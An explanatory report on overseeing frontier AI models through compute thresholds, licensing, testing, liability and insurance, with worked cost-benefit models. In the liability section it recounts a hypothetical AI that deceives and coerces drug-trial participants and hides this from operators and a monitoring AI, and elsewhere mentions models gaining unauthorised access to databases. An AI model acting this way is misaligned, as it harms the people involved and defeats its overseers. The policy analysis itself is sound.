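# Overseeing frontier AI models before training or at deployment

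## What are the stages of building and releasing a frontier model?

An AI model is a program that learns its abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. A single model can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and, given the right tools, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The skills that make these models useful also make them risky. A model that writes good code can also write malware, and criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

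Governments can try to limit the danger from a frontier model before a company trains it, through the computing power that training uses, or after it exists, by testing it, restricting who may use it or ordering the company to withdraw it. Acting before training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but the regulator has to judge something that doesn't exist yet, and computing power is only a rough sign of danger. A regulator that waits can use test results, though by then somebody may have stolen the model or done harm with it. How much each approach can achieve depends on what exists at each stage of development, who holds it, and who else can see it.

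### From reserved chips to trained weights

A model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on an enormous body of text and other data. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. When a user asks for a travel plan, for example, the computer passes the request through the weights to produce one. Inference costs far less than training. From this, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that many more people could misuse a frontier model than could afford to create it.

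A developer has to secure chips long before any weights exist. At this stage it has only a plan, a budget and a claim on computing capacity. Some developers train on their own machines and others rent them from a cloud company. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised processors used for most training) at its Stargate site in Texas, and called the training run its largest ever, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

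A cloud company that rents chips to a developer is the outsider best placed to see what training the developer plans. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that the company can count a customer's chips and hours without seeing the model's design or training data. A developer that owns its data centre has no such outside observer. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops on frontier AI rules, observed that training took place in large clusters of leading-edge chips run by a small number of companies. That concentration has since eased a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes techniques for spreading one training job across several data centres, which leave many projects less dependent on a single large one.

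Staff meanwhile collect and clean the training data, and some developers filter out dangerous knowledge at this point. Pre-training then gives the model its general abilities, in a run that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Engineers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, during the run, so a partly trained model could be stolen well before the run ends. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, a model's life cycle begins at the start of this run and includes whatever the same developer later does to the model. A data center's landlord can see that the chips are busy, but everyone else has to wait for an announcement.

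Pre-training yields a base model, which post-training then refines. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, a method that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from human judgements or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. With Astra, OpenAI for the first time gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. Post-training used to add little to the total computing required. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the computing used for pre-training. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A model can therefore change a good deal after pre-training ends.

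### Counting the calculations

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is a number of operations per second. Speed multiplied by time gives the total. The European Commission writes the sum as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak which the run achieves in practice.

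Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. At full use, an A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Policymakers have used 10^26 FLOP as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Reaching it takes about 530,000 A100-weeks, such as 53,000 chips running for ten weeks. No real run keeps every chip at its peak, and the Commission's own examples assume 50% use, which doubles the figure to about 1.06 million A100-weeks. Faster chips need fewer chip-weeks. The Commission assumes 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's later H100, so at half use, 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 334,000 H100-weeks, or a little over three weeks on 100,000 chips.

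OpenAI gave only one number about Astra's hardware, more than 100,000 GPUs, and that gives us only N. If those GPUs were H100s, three weeks of training would take about 10^26 FLOP, and thirty weeks would take ten times as much.

For many language models, the developer itself can estimate the total training compute from the design alone, as roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers plan both numbers before the run begins, and they have good reason to get them right because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic.

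There is disagreement about which compute to count toward the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because the known statistical relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training, fine-tuning added little, and repeating the measurement for every fine-tuned version would be burdensome. The Commission counts, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission's rule looks better now that so much improvement comes after pre-training. But in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, the rule leaves out the compute used to build the parent model, so a distilled model can inherit abilities that its own total does not reflect.

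### Inside the company

Developers typically alternate post-training with tests until the results meet their specification. Some of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. The weights stay on the developer's servers throughout, and outside testers, whether government institutes or private firms, see what the developer agrees to show them.

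Around this time engineers also build the system that people will use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that screens inputs and outputs. The screening software is separate from the model weights, so it is not included when the weights are copied.

Then employees start using the model for real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than customers get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. They may also give these versions access to company code or the ability to launch training runs. Regulators can learn about a product on the market from complaints, press coverage and independent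 research, but outsiders learn about internal use only what the company chooses to tell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, describes a significant information gap about how companies have arranged it.

The disclosures that do exist tend to come after internal use has begun. Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos model (a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards) gave 24 February 2026 as the start of internal use. In *From Claude Mythos' system card*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter took the card to mean that Anthropic had assessed the model's alignment within 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. The commenter found this hard to reconcile with how capable the company already suspected the model was. This is one reader's inference, made too late to affect the decision. OpenAI's system card for Astra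 describes tighter controls: stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

Kwon and Casper also argue that outsiders should care about internal models even if every released product is safe, because companies use those models to help build the next ones. Decisions that nobody outside the company can see therefore affect what reaches the public later.

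### Release and after

Developers now release many frontier models in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to customers in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT users and cloud customers to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic released a single model in two versions. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners.

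For general release, the developer chooses between keeping the model's weights and publishing them. If it keeps them, it can let customers use the model over the network through an application programming interface (API), and it can log requests, refuse them or close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once the weights are out, nobody can recall them, and copies run on machines the developer does not control, where users can remove safeguards and nobody monitors what they do. Open weights also benefit research, because outsiders can study the model far more closely than they could through an API.

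The line between restricted and open release is not firm. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues record. People with only API access can also copy some of a model's abilities, though more slowly, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to fine-tune LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600.

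Developers also keep changing a model after release, by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new data and tools, without repeating pre-training. Users find abilities that the developer missed. For example, early language models solved problems better once people added a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. A test result therefore applies only to the model as it was when tested, with the tools and prompts the testers tried.

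### Before what, and after what?

Lawyers call a measure ex ante if it acts before an event and ex post if it acts after. People who argue about AI rules often misunderstand each other because they don't name the event. A test of Astra in the week before its release is ex ante with respect to misuse by customers, who don't have access yet. But it is ex post with respect to theft of the weights and harm from internal use, because a thief could already have copied the weights and staff may have been using the model for weeks. Similarly, withdrawing a model after an accident is ex post for that accident but ex ante for later ones.

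Whether a model's weights exist yet is a useful reference point for distinguishing the stages of oversight. Compute-stage oversight works through the computing power a training run needs, before the run starts. It is strictly ex ante because there are no weights yet to steal or misuse. Development-stage oversight covers training, testing and use inside the company, before outside release. Deployment-stage oversight concerns a finished model at or after the decision to release it, and is ex post because the model already exists. A test used to decide whether employees may use a model is therefore development-stage oversight, while a test used to decide whether customers may have it is deployment-stage oversight, even if the same people run both in the same month.

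The instruments open to a government mostly fit more than one of these stages.

| Instrument | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells a regulator about a planned run or a new model | Compute, development, deployment |
| Customer check | A cloud company establishes who is renting very large amounts of compute, and why | Compute |
| Licence | The developer needs a permit to train or to release | Compute, deployment |
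| Cap | The law forbids training above a set amount of compute | Compute |
| Security condition | The developer must protect the weights against theft | Compute (as a condition of starting), development, deployment |
| Test | The developer or an outsider measures dangerous capabilities | Development, deployment |
| Access limit | Only approved staff or customers may use the model | Development, deployment |
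| Monitoring | The developer watches how people use the model and how it behaves | Development, deployment |
| Incident report | The developer tells a regulator or its peers what went wrong | Development, deployment |
| Withdrawal | The developer ends access, by choice or by order | Development, deployment |
| Liability | Courts make the developer answer for harm | After harm at any stage |

Heim and Koessler class tort and criminal law as ex post regulation, and courts do act only after the damage, but a company that expects to be held liable has a reason to be careful from the planning stage on. The instruments differ in how ready they are. Toner and Fist thought that registering models and reporting on them could start at once, but that fixed rules on how to test for danger would have been premature because experts had not agreed on a set of tests. Whether a developer can withdraw a model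 depends on how the model was released, since the developer can shut off an API but cannot disable weights that other people have downloaded.

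## When is it better to prevent a harm than to respond to it?

Liability is the slowest tool a government has, since it works only through the prospect of a court judgment. Safety regulation starts earlier because officials set requirements that a company must meet whether or not it ever hurts anyone. Economists have compared the two since the 1970s, mostly for factories, drugs and cars, and much of their reasoning also applies to frontier AI.

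Much of the later work builds on *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell named four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought societies were mostly sensible to leave ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a chatbot that gives bad tax advice looks like an ordinary accident, while a model that helps somebody make a pathogen looks like a public health hazard.

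### Shavell's four factors and frontier AI

The people who might cause a harm usually know more than regulators about how to prevent it, which favours liability over regulation. A factory owner, for example, knows what a smoke filter costs and how well it works, while an official mostly has to ask. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) distinguishes two kinds of liability by what a court has to work out. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, so the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took too little care, so the court also has to decide how much care was enough. A regulator has to decide how much care is enough too, and has to do so before any harm has happened.

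With frontier AI, the developer holds the weights, the test results and many of the people who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, accepts that the companies have much of the relevant technical expertise. But the case for leaving a decision to the better-informed party assumes that this party knows the risk, and before a training run the developer doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do either. The government may also know things that the developer doesn't. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a case where injurers know one part of the possible harm and the regulator knows another. If injurers underestimate the part that the regulator knows, they take too little care, and a rule can correct this. An intelligence agency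 that knows which foreign services are trying to steal weights is plausibly in the regulator's position.

The ability to pay is where liability looks weakest. In Shavell's model, society wants a company to choose the level of care x that minimises

x + a(x) × h

where a(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and h is the harm. The company, though, minimises

x + a(x) × s × min(h, W)

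where s is the chance that somebody sues and W is the most the company can pay. Suppose the harm would be $1 trillion and the company could pay $50 billion. Even if a lawsuit is certain, the company has reason to weigh only a twentieth of the damage. With an even chance of a lawsuit it weighs a fortieth. And once the harm exceeds W, making it worse changes nothing for the company.

A large enough harm could bankrupt any company, including a large frontier developer. This limits the objection in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's *Litigation and Regulation* (2009) that inability to pay is a problem of small firms more than of the large ones that governments usually regulate. The objection is a good one for most industries. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that most of the expected harm from AI lies in truly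 catastrophic scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. Money is also a poor substitute for a life, even when the company is solvent. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, find that negligence liability alone is inefficient when victims can affect their own exposure and compensation is only partial, as it is after a death or serious injury. They find that the best policy may then combine liability with regulation.

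Shavell shows that when a company has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, insurance can make it more careful or less, depending on whether the insurer can see what precautions it takes. If the insurer can, it can charge careless companies more, and compulsory insurance restores the incentive to be careful. If it can't, insurance weakens the incentive further, and the state may do better to forbid it. An insurer of frontier models would need access to the developer's security and test results, which outsiders mostly lack.

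A company may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to it, or because each of many victims has lost too little to sue. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) expects many AI harms to be traceable to an identifiable system and company, unlike climate change, where no one can link a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. This seems right for a model behind an API, but much less so for stolen or modified weights, because the developer has no logs of their use.

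Weil himself gives an example in which Meta contributes to a harm but no court would hold it liable. Meta releases a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI feels pressed to hurry and releases something that does harm. He concludes that open release may need some direct regulation. He also doubts that companies can keep out state-backed hackers, however much they stand to lose, and suggests that rules and government help with security may be necessary.

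The last of Shavell's factors, administrative cost, normally favours liability, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everybody. The saving is greatest when accidents are rare, but checking everybody costs little when so few companies train frontier models. The cost also depends on what officials check. Shavell's example of an easily enforced rule is one on the height of factory chimneys, which an inspector can see from the road. Training compute is somewhat similar when a developer rents its chips. Establishing whether a developer has taken adequate precautions against a model's misuse costs much more.

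In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell individual companies apart, so it sets the same standard for all of them. The best uniform standard suits a company of average danger, so it is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. Regulation beats liability if companies are likely enough to escape paying for the harm they cause, or if they differ little from each other. A compute threshold applies the same rules to every model above it, which does little damage if those models are about equally dangerous and a lot if they aren't.

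### Using both

Economists long treated rules and lawsuits as alternatives and recommended whichever was cheaper. In a draft paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) illustrate this with two extreme cases. Nobody would require permits for cutting down garden trees when the threat of a lawsuit is enough, or make everyone who breathes dirty air sue the polluters. Yet governments very often use both at once. For example, a drug company has to test a new medicine before it gets a licence, and it is still liable if the medicine injures people.

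Shavell's model gives one reason to combine regulation with liability. A minimum standard constrains companies that expect never to pay for the harm they cause, and liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum. With liability in place, the minimum can be lower than it would have to be alone. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches the same conclusion for companies that can pay and do get sued, but don't know in advance how much care a court will demand.

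Extra care then helps a company in two ways. It reduces the cost of accidents, which matters to the company only to the extent that it expects to pay for them. It also makes a court more likely to find the company's precautions sufficient, in which case the company pays nothing. The first effect alone leads to too little care, because the company discounts accidents for which it may escape liability. The second can be strong enough to make the company overcautious. Whether it takes too little care or too much depends partly on how uncertain the legal standard is. If the company has hardly any idea where the court will draw the line, a little more care barely changes its chances in court, so it takes too little. The draft uses genetic engineering as its example of this much uncertainty and car accidents as the opposite case. Frontier AI today is surely closer to genetic engineering as it was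 in 1987.

Shavell's model implies that a regulator should set a lower safety standard when companies can also be held liable for harm. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation: Comment* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) found a gap in the argument and fixed it with what it calls a mild additional premise. But the lower standard makes sense only if companies expect to pay enough of the damage they cause. If they don't, regulation alone does just as well as regulation combined with liability, and the standard should be as strict as it would be without liability. A regulator could therefore reasonably leave faulty code and bad advice mostly to the courts, while making rules about pathogens or theft of model weights as strict as if no court existed.

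*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, also favours combining prevention with response. Its economic model assumes that nobody knows what adverse effects a new algorithm will have on the public. In this model, neither requiring a regulator's approval nor requiring tests is enough to produce the best outcome. But if testing is cheap, compulsory tests together with liability come close to it, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they do. The analysis covers only harm from putting an algorithm to use, whereas a frontier model can also do harm before testing is finished.

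### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, even though a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or bring down the courts, leaving no way to make the developer pay. His solution is to collect the money earlier, since some smaller accidents reveal that a catastrophe was possible while the developer is still solvent and the courts still function. He proposes that courts respond to these accidents by adding punitive damages, meaning damages on top of the victims' actual losses, equal to the expected harm from the larger risk.

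In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its operators and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in ordinary damages. The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives a further $20 million.

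The reasoning resembles Shavell's argument about taxes. If a pollutant has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm, a firm with only $100,000 can't pay for the harm but can easily pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. Weil rejects a tax of this kind for AI because no one can see how much each laboratory adds to the risk. After a near miss, a jury has a specific incident to examine, so it is better placed to estimate the danger than a regulator who had to write rules before the system failed.

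That is true, but the developer has to act on its own estimate before the failure, when it knows no more than it would under any other scheme. The damages in the example also cover the whole risk only if the failure was certain to come to light. If only one in ten systems with this flaw produced a visible accident before a catastrophe, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion, and the court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if such warning shots are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do nothing about large ones. In a discussion under his summary of the idea, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also conceded that developers might work to eliminate the warning shots and leave the larger danger in place. He would tie the damages to how closely the two risks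 are linked, which a jury would find hard to judge.

American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual loss. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks that courts have the power to make the change but that legislatures are more likely to do so. He was still presenting the same framework in February 2026, in a Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

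Compulsory insurance is the part of Weil's framework that bears most directly on the timing of oversight. A developer would need insurance before training, in an amount based on the model's expected abilities, and again before deployment, in an amount based on the abilities measured in tests. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to insure itself, couldn't proceed. This is compute-stage oversight by an insurer instead of a licensing office, and Weil admits that it is a bit of a hybrid. The insurer would know as little about an untrained model as an official would, but unlike the official, it would lose its own money if it were wrong.

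Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied, among other things, that no set of rules short of a ban on models beyond a certain capability would make arbitrarily capable AI safe. If he is right, the case for detailed safety rules is weaker, but a ban looks more important where the possible loss is large enough.

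### Acting before the facts are in

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy in Britain, gave the best-known account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but can't yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that in the 1900s a British Royal Commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. He advised people to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct later.

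Two economics papers from 1974 show the value of being able to correct a decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land whose value nobody yet knew, and Claude Henry studied irreversible choices more generally. Both analyses showed that it's a mistake to compare the average benefits and costs as they look today, because only someone who has waited to build can act on what they learn later. Someone who ignores this will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

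The same arithmetic applies to publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone. If publication is worth 10 when the model is harmless, which has a 95% chance, and does 100 worth of harm when it isn't, publishing now is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether the model is harmful but cut the benefit to 8, waiting is worth more, at 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. If the developer instead offers the model through an API and can shut it off when trouble appears, so that the loss is only 10, releasing it now is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. The developer then has no reason to wait, because it can undo the release.

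*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, builds the same concern into a model of a whole economy, where firms adopt a powerful new technology sector by sector while society learns how dangerous it is. In the model, adoption should be slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Firms that don't bear the full damage adopt too fast, and applying the same policy to every sector usually isn't enough to correct this.

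All of these results depend on learning something during the delay. If a regulator delays the release of a finished model, people can test it in the meantime. Delaying a training run reveals nothing directly about the model, since it doesn't exist yet, but people can use the time to improve the tests, make the data centre more secure and gain experience with weaker models. A pause before training with no plan for any of this has mostly downsides.

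Recent policy writers call the problem an evidence dilemma. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, this one includes the risk that a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) considered both kinds of entrenchment. They argued that early choices by engineers and legislators shape what is possible for a long time afterwards, and that some harms from AI could be irreversible. They also argued that evidence includes modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened.

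One approach is to favour policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. California's frontier AI law follows this approach, which Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify". Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks. This is sensible as long as the first incidents are survivable, but it is a poor response to a harm that would be catastrophic the first time it occurred.

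### A rule for forbidding a training run

A simple calculation can show when a government should forbid a training run rather than allow it and test the result. Suppose a planned model has probability p of being dangerous. If the developer trains it and it is dangerous, it escapes control before the test with probability q, for example because somebody steals the weights or the model does harm while staff are using it. If it doesn't escape, the test misses the danger with probability m. An escape or a missed danger causes a loss L. If the model is safe, the test wrongly blocks it with probability f. Releasing a safe model is worth B, and training costs C.

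A dangerous model does its damage with probability q + (1 − q)m, so the expected loss from training is p[q + (1 − q)m]L. The expected gain is (1 − p)(1 − f)B, from which the cost C has to come off. Forbidding the run brings no gain and no loss. It is therefore better to forbid training when

p[q + (1 − q)m]L > (1 − p)(1 − f)B − C

The values p = 0.05, m = 0.1, f = 0.05, B = 10 and C = 1 are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. They make the right-hand side 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.025. If q = 0.02, a dangerous model does damage with probability 0.118, and forbidding training is better once L exceeds about 1,360. If q = 0.3, the probability rises to 0.37 and the threshold falls to about 434. So a government that thinks weights are easy to steal should be willing to forbid training when L is about a third as large as it would otherwise need to be.

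Changing the test, with p, B and C as before, gives a less obvious result.

| Test | Break-even L if q = 0.02 | Break-even L if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Useless (m = 1, f = 0.05) | about 160 | about 160 |
| As above (m = 0.1, f = 0.05) | about 1,360 | about 434 |
| Stricter (m = 0.02, f = 0.3) | about 2,850 | about 360 |
| Misses nothing (m = 0, f = 0.05) | 8,025 | 535 |

A test that misses nothing raises the break-even loss almost sixfold if escape is unlikely, but by less than a quarter if escape is likely, because the test then comes too late for many of the dangerous models. When q = 0.3, the stricter test even makes training less attractive, since it blocks many safe models and prevents little extra harm.

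Suppose one unit stands for $500 million, so that a training run costs $500 million and a safe model is worth $5 billion. The break-even losses are then about $680 billion and $217 billion, and a $1 trillion catastrophe would justify a ban in both cases. But this result depends heavily on p. With Weil's 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is only 4 units, about half the expected gain, and the run should go ahead. Most of the disagreement about forbidding training is about p, which a regulator has to judge mainly from the amount of compute before training begins.

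Neither q nor m should be zero. Singer and colleagues mention models that have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and testers sometimes miss what a model can do.

A developer that counts only its own losses in this calculation gets a different answer, for Shavell's reason. If it can lose at most 200 units, then with q = 0.3 its expected loss never exceeds 3.7, however large L is, so it will always want to train.

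The rule leaves out several things, most importantly that a government can allow training under conditions. Take q = 0.3 and L = 600. Unconditional training has an expected loss of 11.1 against a gain of 8.025, so a ban is better. But if security measures could bring q down to 0.02, the expected loss would be 3.54, and training would be worth about 4.5 before paying for the security. The government should then prefer a licence that requires those measures to a ban, as long as they cost less than 4.5, which is more than four times the cost of the training itself. Postponing the run until the security is ready could achieve much the same result, but later. An outright ban makes sense only when no affordable condition reduces the risk enough.

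The rule also leaves out any benefit before release. A developer that uses the model for its own research may gain from it even if the test later blocks its release. If that gain is worth 3 units to society, the break-even loss at q = 0.3 rises from 434 to about 596. But internal use also gives more people access to the model and creates more chances for it to do harm, so q is likely to rise too, and some of the benefit may go only to the developer.

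Finally, other developers may train a similar model anyway. If a rival abroad would have gone ahead regardless, its risk exists with or without the ban, and the ban still removes the domestic risk. But a ban can increase the total risk if it creates an opening for a less careful developer. Suppose it stops a careful developer, with q = 0.02, and there is an even chance that a careless one, with q = 0.3, trains an equally dangerous model in its place. The probability of damage from a dangerous model then rises from 0.118 to 0.185. On the other hand, a rival that can't afford the training run may be counting on stealing the weights or imitating the finished model, and a ban would prevent that.

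## How would oversight before training work?

A government can attach conditions to a training run only if it learns about the run in time. Researchers have proposed ways for it to find out, mostly borrowed from banking and nuclear safety. Most of these schemes involve the developer, the data centre operator and a regulator.

Suppose a developer plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a new model and wants to rent 100,000 H100 chips. By the European Commission's formula, the run would take about 70 days if the chips ran at half their peak speed.

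### From declaration to decision

The developer, which has already estimated the size of the run to reserve chips, now declares the run to the regulator. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would begin with a simple notice and require a risk assessment as models become more dangerous. The assessment would cover the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its plans for testing. It could be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already write safety cases, but engineers can calculate a good deal about a reactor before it is built. An AI developer can only point to earlier models and guess what more compute will add.

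Next, the cloud company would check the customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, took this idea from banks, which have to establish who their clients are. When they wrote, American cloud companies had no such duty towards customers who rented advanced chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the company would need to find out who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Egan and Heim add that the check should make sure the customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent chips for itself.

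The cloud company also checks the scale of the run. Egan and Heim would define the threshold as a total number of operations, which cloud companies can easily calculate from the chip-hours they bill. At half their peak speed, H100s take about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. The developer in the example uses 2.4 million a day and would reach that threshold after 23 days. As Ansari describes the scheme, the cloud company would also set warnings at fractions of the threshold, and one set at half would come after about 12 days. By then the developer has a partly trained model, so tracking usage is mainly useful for catching developers who declared too little or nothing at all. The reservation gives an earlier signal, because a customer who asks for 100,000 chips for ten weeks reveals the size of the run before it starts.

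After comparing the two accounts of the run, the regulator can record it and let it go ahead, allow it on conditions, or refuse. The obvious conditions are protecting the weights and testing on a schedule. For security, Belfield points to a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level three should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached it. A regulator that had required level three that year would have stopped every frontier run until the companies met it. As precedents for refusal, Belfield cites rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, which need approval in advance.

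The check continues during the training run. Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and send cryptographic puzzles to chips at random. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be in use for an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. If the developer breaks the conditions, the cloud company can cut off its access. Egan and Heim see this as a large advantage of rented chips over exported ones, which a government can't take back.

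### What the operator can see

Compute is a better point of control than a developer's data, methods or weights. Ansari's reasons come from earlier work, including that of Sastry and colleagues. Compute is detectable, since a large run needs a lot of hardware and electricity. It is excludable, meaning that a government can keep advanced chips from someone but can hardly do the same with a published method or a copied file. It is also quantifiable, because anyone with the right records can count operations.

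The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in their production, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts nuclear exports, controls. He expects that regulators could focus on five to ten large companies. He also admits that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms or distributed training let developers do without huge concentrations of chips.

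Without reading a customer's code, a cloud company can count chip-hours and probably tell from basic technical data about the company's hardware whether a job is large-scale training or inference (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. And if one job in a thousand were AI training, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. Classifiers are much more useful if the company applies them only to the few customers with tens of thousands of chips.

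The cloud company can't tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test. If the regulator allows a run on condition that the developer tests for knowledge of pathogens halfway through, the regulator has to send an inspector or take the developer's word that the test took place. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's operator during processing, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

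Heim and colleagues would impose the same duties on developers that own their data centres, so that they couldn't avoid the rules by calling the use internal. This would close the legal gap, but the regulator would have only the company's own account of the training run, so it would need its own auditors in those cases.

### From notification to a cap

The proposals differ most in what the government may do with the information. The mildest only require reporting, as did President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Egan and Heim's scheme is a little stricter because the government could also require cloud companies to refuse customers it considers dangerous.

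Under a licence, a developer must satisfy the regulator before it can start training. In Belfield's version, licensing grows out of notification over several years, and the threshold rises over time so that it applies only to a few frontier systems. The government could enforce the licence by allowing only compliant companies to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

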